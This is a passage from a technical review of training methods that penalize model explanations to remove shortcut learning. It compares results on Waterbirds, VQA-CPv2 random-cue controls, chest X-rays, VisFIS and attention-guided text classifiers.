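They tested it on Waterbirds-100, a version of the bird photographs in which every training landbird is on land and every training waterbird is on water. With boxes for a random 1 percent of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4 to 56.1 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.2 percent. That is a clear gain for so few annotations. But with two classes, 56 percent is not much better than chance, and the background evidently still had a strong influence.

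The researchers also reversed the task, asking for the background instead of the bird and treating the area outside the box as relevant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6 to 62.8 percent. The same photographs and boxes therefore helped with both tasks when the loss favoured the appropriate region.

### Text from other sources

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether penalties help language models on text from outside their training domain. They trained a classifier on short film reviews in which people had marked the words that supported each label. An added loss pushed the model's attribution scores up for marked words and down for all others. They combined three explainers with six ways of measuring the mismatch between attributions and marks, then tested the resulting 18 versions on product reviews, restaurant reviews and long film reviews.

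Without the added loss, the model scored 94.2 percent on the short film reviews and 89.8 percent on the long ones. One of the better penalized versions, which used the gradient multiplied by the input as its explainer and the mean absolute error to measure mismatch, scored 94.1 percent on the short reviews and 95.5 percent on the long ones. With this version, the score rose from 92.1 to 94.6 percent on restaurant reviews and from 90.7 to 92.0 percent on product reviews. The unpenalized model's scores on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three training runs, so some of the gain there may come from avoiding an occasional bad run.

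Other versions did harm. Accuracy on the long reviews ranged from 74.7 to 96.7 percent across the 18 versions. All of them scored between 93.8 and 94.9 percent on the short reviews they were trained for, so someone with only short reviews could not have told the good versions from the bad. The worst results came from an explainer that was itself a trained model. Joshi and colleagues suggest this was because they had trained it to match the human marks but not to be faithful to the classifier.

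They also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a different collection of sentence pairs, F1 rose from 46.2 to 55.3 in the best case. A stricter test used contrast sets, in which small edits to an example change its meaning. It measured how often a model got the original and every edited version right. For sentence pairs, this figure was 16.8 percent without the added loss and at most 19.3 percent with it. For film reviews, it rose from 73.9 to as much as 81.8 percent. So on sentence pairs, the models improved on data from elsewhere but got almost no better at following changes of meaning.

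### Comparisons with other remedies

Plain training is a weak baseline because other remedies for shortcuts exist. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) requires a group label for each training example and concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Last-layer retraining keeps a network's learned features and refits only its final layer, using data that are balanced between groups or weighted towards examples the network predicts poorly.

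Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compare a new penalty with GroupDRO. Their method replaces the mask with a second network. The first network, the label classifier, learns the actual task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds. The second, the confounder classifier, learns to predict the shortcut, here the background. For each training image, the program computes a GradCAM map for both networks, $M^y$ and $M^c$, and penalizes their similarity $S$:

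$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{confounder}}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(M^y,M^c)$$

If both networks use the same region, the label classifier is probably using the shortcut, and the similarity penalty pushes their maps apart. The method needs no hand-drawn masks, but every training image needs a label for its shortcut. Medina and colleagues treat the gradients inside GradCAM as constants, which avoids second derivatives, though training two networks still takes about twice as long as training one. The similarity penalty adjusts both networks, so it can also fall because the confounder classifier starts using a different region, which only that classifier's own loss discourages.

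*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) gets its markings from a model that links images with text. Given the word "bird" and a list of words for scenery, that model marks where the bird is. After the classifier has trained normally for a while, an added loss pulls its activation map, a heat map similar to GradCAM's, towards the marked region. Both maps sum to one, so any weight that moves onto the bird comes off the background. Yang compares this method with a form of last-layer retraining that needs no group labels.

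The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The eX2L figures are for the version that measures similarity by the mean absolute difference between the maps. "Other remedy" means GroupDRO for Medina and colleagues, and last-layer retraining for Yang.

| Study | Test data | Plain training | Other remedy | Explanation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and colleagues | Coloured digits | 25.1 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
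| | Waterbirds | 23.7 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| | CelebA (hair colour; shortcut: gender) | 39.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| | Spawrious, easy (dog breeds; shortcut: scenery) | 84.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| | Spawrious, hard | 54.9 | 54.4 | 66.3 |
| Yang | Waterbirds, 95% on usual background | 71.2 | 90.4 | 87.1 |
| | Waterbirds, 100% on usual background | 40.3 | 38.4 | 84.8 |
| | Decoy MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 |
| | RedMeat (five meat dishes) | 48.0 | 58.2 | 60.9 |

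The gains over plain training are often very large, but much of eX2L's gain probably comes from balanced batches. Medina and colleagues trained eX2L and GroupDRO on batches with equal numbers from every group, while plain training used random batches. Balanced batches remove much of the correlation between shortcut and label on their own. The researchers also screened eleven similarity measures, each with both kinds of batch. Worst-group accuracy on validation images rose from 0 to 22 percent with random batches to 55 to 68 percent with balanced ones for the coloured digits, and from 16 to 53 percent to 80 to 86 percent for Waterbirds.

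The comparison doesn't include plain training on balanced batches, which would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling. GroupDRO is the closest substitute, and eX2L beats it only slightly on the coloured digits and Waterbirds, and not at all on CelebA or the easy dog photographs. With cosine similarity instead of the mean absolute difference, eX2L equals GroupDRO on CelebA. The plain baseline on Waterbirds looks unusually weak. Its standard deviation over three runs was 21 points, and Yang's plain networks did far better on a version of the same task.

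eX2L got its best result on the hard dog photographs, where each breed appears with two backgrounds in training and the pairings change in the test. It beat GroupDRO by a substantial 11.9 points, although the standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 points, and with two of the five similarity measures it did worse than plain training by more than eight points. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, its lead over GroupDRO shrank to 2.8 points.

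In Yang's two versions of Waterbirds, explanations are worth the effort when no training birds appear on the unusual background. If 5 percent of them do, last-layer retraining can give those birds more weight, and it beats the explanation-based method. Without such birds to weight, retraining does no better than plain training, and the classifier needs outside information about what matters, which the markings supply.

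Several differences may explain why the 84.8 percent on Waterbirds-100 is far above the 56.1 percent that Rao and colleagues reached. Yang had a marking for every image instead of 1 percent of them, and chose the training settings on validation images with birds on both backgrounds, while Rao and colleagues' validation images shared the shortcut. The timing of the loss also mattered, since applying it from the start of training instead of after a period of normal training gave only 63.4 percent.

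In another of Yang's tests, a model trained with an input-gradient penalty based on the same markings scored 40.9 percent, no better than plain training. This and the skin-lesion result suggest that the penalty that did best on Decoy MNIST transfers poorly to large photographs.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under conditions meant to resemble medical imaging, with few images and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation data. Methods based on explanations generally did better than GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. One of them penalizes sensitivity to a direction inside the network that represents the shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent, but it uses an explainer to generate altered training images and does not penalize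 the explanation. Delzer and Bender applied GroupDRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, which may have put the method at a disadvantage because it is usually used from the start of training.

They also found that most of the methods needed group labels that are rarely available. An automatic tool for finding the groups had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Choosing settings also became unreliable because the validation data contained so few exceptions.

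### Confined, spread out or unknown

Differences between studies make it hard to tell how the type of shortcut affects the results. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this problem by planting all three shortcuts in the same kind of clothing pictures. They compared penalties on attributions with a method that uses the same masks to make extra training images showing only the garment.

The garment-only images helped most with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, since keeping only the garment removes both. Their average gain reached 4.8 points, compared with at most 1.6 for the penalties. The gains were weaker with a colour cast, which also tints the garment and so remains in the garment-only images. Here the penalties came closer to the garment-only method, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training data had no shortcut,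 and there was little to gain when the shortcut was weak.

Even these modest figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues, like Friedrich and colleagues, used images with random shortcuts to choose how strongly to apply each method.

A spread-out shortcut can be much harder to remove, as Rieger and colleagues found with coloured digits. On test images with inverted colours, accuracy was 0.2 percent both without a penalty and with the input-gradient penalty. Expected gradients reached 10 percent, the level of random guessing, but only by making the network give the same answer every time. CDEP's penalty on single pixels raised accuracy to 31 percent, far below the 97 percent it achieved on Decoy MNIST.

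Words are easier to isolate, even when their position varies. Rieger and colleagues inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. CDEP raised accuracy on reviews without this pattern from 56.6 to 75.4 percent. When "the" and "a" indicated the label instead, CDEP raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.2 percent.

Penalizing a known, confined shortcut also takes fewer annotations. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) applies its penalty across a neighbourhood around each training example. It reports that this penalty beat earlier ones on every dataset tested and worked with 20 percent of the examples annotated.

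If nobody knows the shortcut, annotators can still mark what should matter, and the loss can penalize reliance on everything else. *ER-Test* tried this on film reviews, with moderate gains from some versions and declines from others. Yang's method was tested this way on RedMeat, where the training photographs contain wrong labels, odd colours and distracting sauces, and the test photographs are cleaner. It raised accuracy on the worst class from 48.0 to 60.9 percent, only slightly ahead of last-layer retraining. Yang's Decoy MNIST result is a weaker test of unknown shortcuts than it appears, because the list of background words included "corner" and "patch", which describe the shortcut.

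Ross and colleagues trained a series of networks without any annotation, pushing each one to use different reasons from those before it. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round was enough to restore normal accuracy, but some networks went back to using the squares in the last round. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

### Accuracy on unchanged data

Rao and colleagues measured how much F1 networks lose when they give up a shortcut that still works. They used PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs in which the test images resemble the training images. A person in the picture is good evidence for a bicycle in both sets, and guidance discourages the network from using it. Moving more attribution into the boxes generally lowered F1, but the loss could be small. With boxes on 25 images, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to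 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Some networks improved on both measures, in one case by 7.2 points for attribution and 1.4 for F1.

Penalized models do not always do worse on the original data. CDEP slightly improved results on the full set of skin photographs, patches included, and the *ER-Test* models did about as well on their original film reviews as before. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped by a comparatively large amount when they combined all their objectives, and the combination did not reliably keep the gains of the best single objective.

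Average accuracy fell more on CelebA. Blond men make up about 1 percent of its training images, so a network that associates blond hair with women is usually right. eX2L more than doubled accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy from 95.6 to 90.8 percent. GroupDRO lowered it to 91.9 percent, so most of this loss was not specific to penalizing explanations.

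## Do the gains come from the right reasons?

A penalized model can do better on shifted data without learning better reasons, because any added loss term changes how a network trains. Researchers can control for this by repeating the training with meaningless markings in place of the human ones and checking whether accuracy rises as much.

### Random cues in visual question answering

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on HINT and SCR, the two methods that reward a model for using the image regions people consider relevant. They tested on VQA-CPv2, where answer frequencies differ between the training and test data. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test, so a model that guesses from the wording of the question does badly.

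The researchers fine-tuned a trained question-answering model, UpDn, on the questions that had human cues, meaning importance scores for the regions of the image. They then repeated the fine-tuning with three kinds of bad cues. Irrelevant cues reversed the human scores, so a region scored 0.9 got 0.1. Fixed random cues gave each region a random number between 0 and 1. Variable random cues changed these numbers on every pass through the data, so the model had to favour different regions each time.

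The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a version of the data in which the answer frequencies stay the same. The last row shows results for a penalty that uses no cues.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
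| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, variable random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, variable random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Zero-answer penalty | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Whatever the cues were, HINT gained about eight points on the test and SCR about nine. Significance tests found no reliable difference between versions of the same method. The human cues did have some effect on individual answers. HINT with human cues and the other versions of HINT were both right or both wrong on 90 to 92 percent of questions, compared with 94 to 97 percent among the other versions. But these differences cancelled out in the total score.

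Nearly all the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1 percent to 65.2 with HINT and human cues, and to 67.2 with HINT and irrelevant cues. A model can improve on the yes/no questions in this test simply by answering "no" less often. On open-ended questions, HINT with human cues raised accuracy only from 47.2 percent to 47.5. Good cues may matter where the answer is harder to guess, since SCR scored 48.0 percent on open-ended questions with human cues and 45.1 with random ones. However, the significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so this difference may be noise.

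### How a meaningless penalty can help

The form of HINT's loss shows what random cues do. The loss adds up the differences $|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|$ for all pairs of regions that the network ranks in the wrong order, where $\alpha_r$ is the sensitivity of the correct answer to region $r$. If the program draws a new target order in every pass, each pair is in the wrong order half the time, whatever the network does. The average loss is then

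$$\mathbb E[L]=\tfrac12\sum_{r<r'}\lvert\alpha_r-\alpha_{r'}\rvert$$

which is lowest when the answer is equally sensitive to every region. Nothing in this encourages the model to find the banana or the cow. It acts as regularization, a general pressure that makes a network fit its training data less closely. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the pressure makes the model forget which answers were common in training, and that this is enough to raise accuracy when the test reverses those frequencies.

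They tested this idea with a penalty that involves neither cues nor an explainer. UpDn gives each possible answer its own score between 0 and 1, and the added term pulls every score towards zero, including that of the correct answer:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(\hat y,\,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(\hat y,\,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for such scores. For an answer with score $p$, the second term pushes the logit down with a gradient of size $\lambda p$, so it pushes hardest on the answers the model already scores highest. On yes/no questions, that is often "no". If training continued until the two terms balanced, every score would be divided by $1+\lambda$, and the model's answers would not change. The benefit must therefore depend on stopping earlier or on the network's inability to fit both terms exactly. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training questions,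 the model scored 48.9 percent on the test, slightly above HINT with human cues.

HINT, SCR and the zero-answer penalty all lowered accuracy on the training questions, by 6 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues take this as further evidence of regularization, because a model that had learned to use the image properly should do well on both training and test questions. This argument is weaker than the one from random cues, because truly removing a shortcut would also cause some loss of accuracy on data where the shortcut works, including the training questions and VQAv2. The similar gains from human and random cues rule out better use of the image as the main cause.

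The researchers also measured how often a correct answer was properly grounded, meaning that the region it was most sensitive to was among the three that people rated most relevant. With human cues, this was true of only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's, though both shares were higher than with bad cues. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention was 0.01 without HINT, 0.05 when HINT used fixed random cues, and 0.10 when it used human cues. Human cues therefore made the explanations slightly more plausible, but accuracy did not depend on this. Both measures rely on gradients, which can miss a region that matters, so the true share of well-grounded answers could be higher.

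### Accuracy and overlap in chest X-rays

If penalties work by redirecting a model to the right features, the models that improve most should be those whose attributions move most towards the expert's mask. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested this on X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* and found little sign of the link they had expected to confirm.

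They built two tasks with a known shortcut. In the heart task, a network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections, and 90 percent of the sick patients in the training data came from one collection. In the view task, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90 percent of the sick patients were X-rayed from the same direction (front to back or back to front). The validation and test data reversed each correlation. The heart task's mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the view task's masks were boxes that doctors had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

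The researchers compared five ways of using the masks:

- **Masked training** shows the network only images in which the pixels outside the mask have been shuffled.
- **ActDiff** shows it both the original image $x$ and the shuffled copy $x_{\text{masked}}$, and penalizes the distance between their representations $h$ near the end of the network: $\lambda\lVert h(x_{\text{masked}})-h(x)\rVert_2$.
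- **The adversarial method** has the same aim as ActDiff, but trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and the classifier to fool it.
- **GradMask** penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.
- **The input-gradient penalty** is the one Ross and colleagues introduced.

GradMask and the input-gradient penalty are explanation penalties in the strict sense. ActDiff computes no attributions, but it uses the mask for the same purpose and covers both large and tiny changes to the background.

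The table gives AUC on the test data and the overlap between the mask and the attributions, which here are input gradients. To measure overlap, the researchers selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains, then divided the area shared with the mask by the area covered by either. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the network tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

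| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the view task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap with the doctors' boxes fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was 0.49, which is about chance and useless for diagnosis. The rise from 0.20 suggests that the network had largely stopped ranking patients by view but had not learned to recognize pneumonia. In the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, while masked training had the highest AUC but slightly less overlap than plain training. When the researchers removed the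 correlation between disease and hospital, GradMask still raised overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94.

The poor results of the input-gradient penalty are weak evidence against strong versions of it. The search for settings covered strengths from 0.0001 to 10 and selected 0.0001 in both tasks, which leaves the penalty with almost no effect. GradMask may also have had an advantage because it acts directly on the class scores, without the factor $(1-2p)^2$ that makes the input-gradient penalty vanish when a two-class network gives both classes equal probability.

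An appendix result suggests that ActDiff's success in the view task comes from general regularization. Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of penalty strengths and selected about one trillionth, which gave a test AUC of 0.71, as good as with the original strength of 1.6. A term multiplied by a trillionth can hardly affect training, although they suspect that the penalty is unusually powerful on these images because the masks are small. Something else about the procedure probably produced much of the gain. One possibility is the learning rate, which was about 600 times lower than for plain training, although the search for plain training covered equally low rates. Another is that ActDiff also passes a scrambled copy of every image through the network, which can shift the running averages the network uses to rescale its signals. When the correlation between disease and view was removed,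 the same near-zero penalty gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for plain training. A general loss of fit would lower the AUC in this way, and would help only when the training correlation is misleading.

The gains also depended on using validation data with the shortcut reversed to choose settings. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images and the penalty strength was set to 1, ActDiff and GradMask scored 0.33 and 0.37 in the view task, no better than plain training at 0.37. In the heart task, GradMask still beat plain training, 0.74 to 0.64.

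### Shortcuts inside the mask

Results on synthetic images were much closer to what the researchers had expected. The network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, and a small box in a bottom corner indicated the correct answer in training but the wrong answer in the test. Plain training gave an AUC of 0. All the mask-based methods improved on this, and across the models, higher AUC went with higher overlap.

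The box is outside the mask and the crosses are inside it, so moving attribution into the mask takes it off the shortcut. Evidence of an X-ray's hospital or view can appear inside the mask too. Viviano and colleagues show that the average images of sick and healthy patients in the view task differ in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A penalty multiplies the gradient by 0 at every pixel inside the mask, so a network that recognizes the view from the lungs isn't penalized. Its attributions would overlap well with an expert's drawing of the lungs, but its diagnoses would still fail when the correlation reversed. A more careful drawing would not help, because the shortcut and the signs of disease occupy the same pixels. ActDiff has the same problem, since the shuffled copy keeps everything inside the mask.

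Overlap can also be low for a network that has not learned the shortcut. During masked training on the crosses, the network was never given an intact corner box. It solved the task, but its attributions still highlighted the box at test time. Viviano and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks applying the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so a detector that learned edges from the crosses also responds to the edges of a box. If so, attribution outside the mask is a poor guide to whether the network depends on what is there, which may partly explain why overlap and accuracy diverged on the X-rays.

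The researchers do not claim that the link is absent in general. They had only 5,542 training images for the heart task and 2,696 for the view task, the correlations reversed completely between training and test, and results varied considerably between runs. They also studied only medical images, and they recommend testing other settings before drawing strong conclusions. Overlaps in the view task are low for every method, so differences of a few hundredths deserve little weight. Despite these limits, better overlap was neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy in these experiments.

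### When human markings do help

The strongest reply to the random-cue result came from Ying, Hase and Bansal, in *VISFIS* (2022), who set out to find a way of using human markings that passes the control. They combine the ordinary loss with four others:

- **Sufficiency** trains the model to give the right answer when it sees only the important regions.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to spread its probability evenly over the answers when it sees only unimportant regions.
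- **Invariance** penalizes attribution on unimportant regions.
- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the attributions and the human scores.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change what the model sees in training, while invariance and alignment act on its explanations.

On CLEVR-XAI, a collection of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, the combination raised UpDn's accuracy under shifted answer frequencies from 36.8 to 43.8 percent. With random markings, accuracy fell to 33.3 percent. Two collections of real photographs showed the same pattern. On GQA, accuracy rose from 31.8 to 34.9 percent with human markings and fell to 29.9 percent with random ones. On VQA-HAT, it rose from 28.8 to 31.2 percent with human markings and fell to 27.5 percent with random ones. The VQA-HAT figures cover only open-ended questions, so a weaker habit of saying "no" can't explain the gain. In the same tests,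 HINT and SCR did not reliably beat models trained without human markings.

Random markings probably do harm here because the losses constrain the model more than HINT's ranking does. With random markings, the sufficiency loss trains the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, and the uncertainty loss trains it to be unsure when it sees regions that do contain it.

Ying and colleagues also tested each loss alone on CLEVR-XAI. Alignment added 4.8 points to accuracy on shifted data, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. The sufficiency loss still added 2.3 points when it kept randomly chosen regions instead of important ones, so more than half of its gain did not require human knowledge. Of the explainers they tried for the attribution losses, the plain input gradient worked best, ahead of expected gradients and methods that remove parts of the input.

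These gains did not come from more plausible explanations overall. The full combination was far more accurate than plain training, but its attributions had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human scores, compared with 0.29 for plain training. Across all the models, plausibility and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.14).

The researchers found a different pattern when they looked at individual predictions and took faithfulness into account. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions an explanation ranked highest and watching the model's confidence. When the explanation was highly faithful, the model was right about 90 percent of the time if the explanation was also as plausible as possible, and about 12 percent of the time if it was as implausible as possible. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. This fits the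 idea that the right reasons produce right answers, and it explains why overlap with a mask can mislead. However, the researchers note that this correlation need not be causal.

Ying and colleagues also tested behaviour directly by measuring accuracy on important regions alone, confidence on unimportant regions alone, and stability when unimportant regions changed. Ordinary accuracy on unshifted data predicted accuracy on shifted data with a correlation of 0.86, and adding these three measures did not improve the prediction. All of these results come from models that receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so they may not extend to ordinary image classifiers.

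Such lists can be incomplete or wrong. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30 percent of their GQA training questions came with a list containing all the information needed for an answer. If the detector has missed the cow or labelled it a horse, training the model to rely on that region teaches it nothing useful. The usual method of transferring human markings to detected objects, which uses location alone, also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but fewer than half of them were.

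They corrected the missing or wrong objects in training and tested on questions with complete information. Under shifted answer frequencies, the corrections alone raised UpDn's accuracy from 55.9 to 62.5 percent. HINT added another 1.6 points, SCR 1.8 and VisFIS 6.3. Without the corrections, HINT had lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and SCR and VisFIS had added only 0.2 and 1.7. Markings matched by content also did better than markings matched by location, which is some evidence that the accuracy of the markings matters. But the benefits were inconsistent on VQA-HAT, where questions depend more on common sense and it is less clear which objects are relevant. The corrections also need a full description of each image, so they are more useful for analysing the methods than for improving models in use.

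High accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test is weak evidence that a model answers for the right reasons, with or without an explanation penalty. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), the same researchers showed that UpDn answered 36 percent of the test questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and only 14 percent correctly while relying on them. They built a harder test by keeping a question and replacing the object it asks about, so that the answer to a question about a cat becomes "dog" or "bird". UpDn's accuracy on this test was 16 percent, and it got fewer than 4 percent of the questions right without proper grounding. After training on corrected object lists, with no explanation penalty, its accuracy rose to 64 percent.

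### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared garment-only training with attribution penalties, both versions of the VisFIS losses. On their clothing pictures, sufficiency, not alignment, improved accuracy most. Even weak attribution losses changed the explanations, and strengthening them further had little effect. The study had no random-mask control, so it cannot show how much of the small change in behaviour came from the content of the masks. The researchers leave training towards deliberately uninformative masks to future work. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention to match object outlines, consistently improved attention, but gains in task performance were more modest and depended on the setting.

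*GazeAct* (2026), a study of robots that learn to handle objects, matches the control more closely. The researchers recorded where human operators looked and trained the robot's attention to match. For comparison, they also trained it with targets that spread attention evenly over the image, targets that concentrated it in the centre, and predictions from a program that estimates which areas attract the eye. Real human gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so it helped more than shaping attention in some general way. However, fixed targets, whether even or central, are a milder test than random ones, and better task performance does not show that a shortcut has been removed.

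*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) tested meaningless explanations in training without an explanation penalty. The researchers fine-tuned language models to classify conversations and produce an explanation with each label. Replacing the explanations with random words still beat training without explanations in most versions of the test, which the researchers attribute to regularization by noise. The exception was words drawn at random from a dictionary, which gave similar or slightly worse results on several datasets. Coherent explanations did better than any of the random ones. Part of the gain therefore came from the extra text and part from its content, which the researchers could not have separated by comparing coherent explanations only with no explanations.

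*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found the opposite ranking when training a model to reason about images. Hiding random parts of the image during training worked better than hiding the meaningful ones. The researchers attribute this to random masks removing enough information without deleting a whole block of important content. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), by contrast, an explanation-guided loss improved accuracy with masks from two fixed sources, and improved it further with masks the system learned to generate for the task. The value of a meaningful mask evidently depends on how training uses it, so a random-mask result for one method does not carry over to another.

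## Does the shortcut also vanish from explanations that were not penalized?

Random masks can show whether a mask's content affected accuracy, but not whether the network has stopped using what the mask covers. A more direct check is to penalize one explainer's explanations during training, then compute attributions with other explainers that were not used in training. If attribution to the shortcut falls only in the penalized explanations, training may have changed little else. If it falls in all of them, the network probably relies on the shortcut less.

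Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, argue that improvement in the guided explanation is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model relies less on the shortcut, because the loss directly trains for that improvement. A theorem on manipulated explanations shows that a network's gradients can change almost arbitrarily while its outputs on the data stay the same.

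Explainers also disagree about networks trained without the penalty. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a network trained on housing data, the two put pairs of features in the same order only 56 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. A mismatch between the guided and held-out explainers after training therefore proves little. Comparing each held-out explainer's scores with and without the penalty is more informative.

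### Guiding the attention of a text classifier

Ferreira and colleagues did this with a language model that classified short film reviews as positive or negative. The added loss was the mean absolute error between the attributions and the words people had marked as supporting the label. They guided one of three explainers at a time:

- **Top-layer attention** uses only the attention weights of the last layer.
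- **Attention rollout** combines the attention weights of all layers.
- **Gradient times input** multiplies each input value by its gradient.

ALTI and DecompX were used only as checks. Both trace each word's contribution through the whole network. DecompX also covers the parts of each layer outside the attention step, and one version includes the final classifier. They were the most faithful of the explainers used, judged by how the plain model's confidence changed when the highest-ranked words were kept or removed.

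The table gives the probability, in percent, that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. The guided explainer is in bold. "Joint" means the usual sum of two losses, and "constrained" means a stricter procedure that forces the explanation loss close to its minimum.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
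|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
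| Constrained, gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Joint guidance of the top-layer attention raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6, while both DecompX scores stayed at about 58. But the ALTI score rose from 59.0 to 64.5, an increase of about twice its standard deviation over 15 runs, so the model may have come to rely slightly more on the marked words. The change is still far smaller than the attention map suggests.

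The researchers also checked whether guided and plain models ranked the words of a text differently. As a baseline, they used the difference between two plain models, which comes from random variation in training. Guided models differed from plain ones about as much as plain ones differed from each other, except in the attention map itself.

### Why the top layer can mislead

As with "Posting" in the newsgroup posts, a word can affect the output through the representations of other words. Suppose annotators marked "great" in a review, and a lower layer copies information about the film's title into the representation of "great". The top layer can then put all its attention on "great", as it was trained to do, and the output will still depend on the title.

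Rollout can detect this. If $A_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, rollout averages it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of each representation that passes through the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results:

$$\bar A_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I),\qquad R_l=\bar A_l\,R_{l-1}$$

In the first layer of an example two-layer model, "great" gives 80 percent of its attention to the title and 20 percent to itself. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these shares to 40 and 60 percent. In the second layer, the position that feeds the classifier attends only to "great". Rollout gives "great" a score of 0.3 and the title 0.2, and the other 0.5 stays with the classifier's own position. Top-layer attention gives "great" a score of 1 and the title 0.

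The two explainers also put different pressure on the network during training. By the product rule, the change in rollout with a weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial R_l}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\bar A_l}{\partial\theta}R_{l-1}+\bar A_l\frac{\partial R_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

The second term passes the correction to the attention in the layer below, and from there to every lower layer. A loss on top-layer attention has no such term. It can still change the lower layers, because their output determines the top layer's attention weights, but it doesn't constrain how they mix words.

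Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hides" implausible computation in the lower layers, because joint attention guidance made attributions more plausible only at the top layer. But this would also happen if the lower layers worked as before and only the final attention weights changed. In either case, the model would still rely on unmarked words even though its attention map looked much better.

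### The cost of guiding every layer

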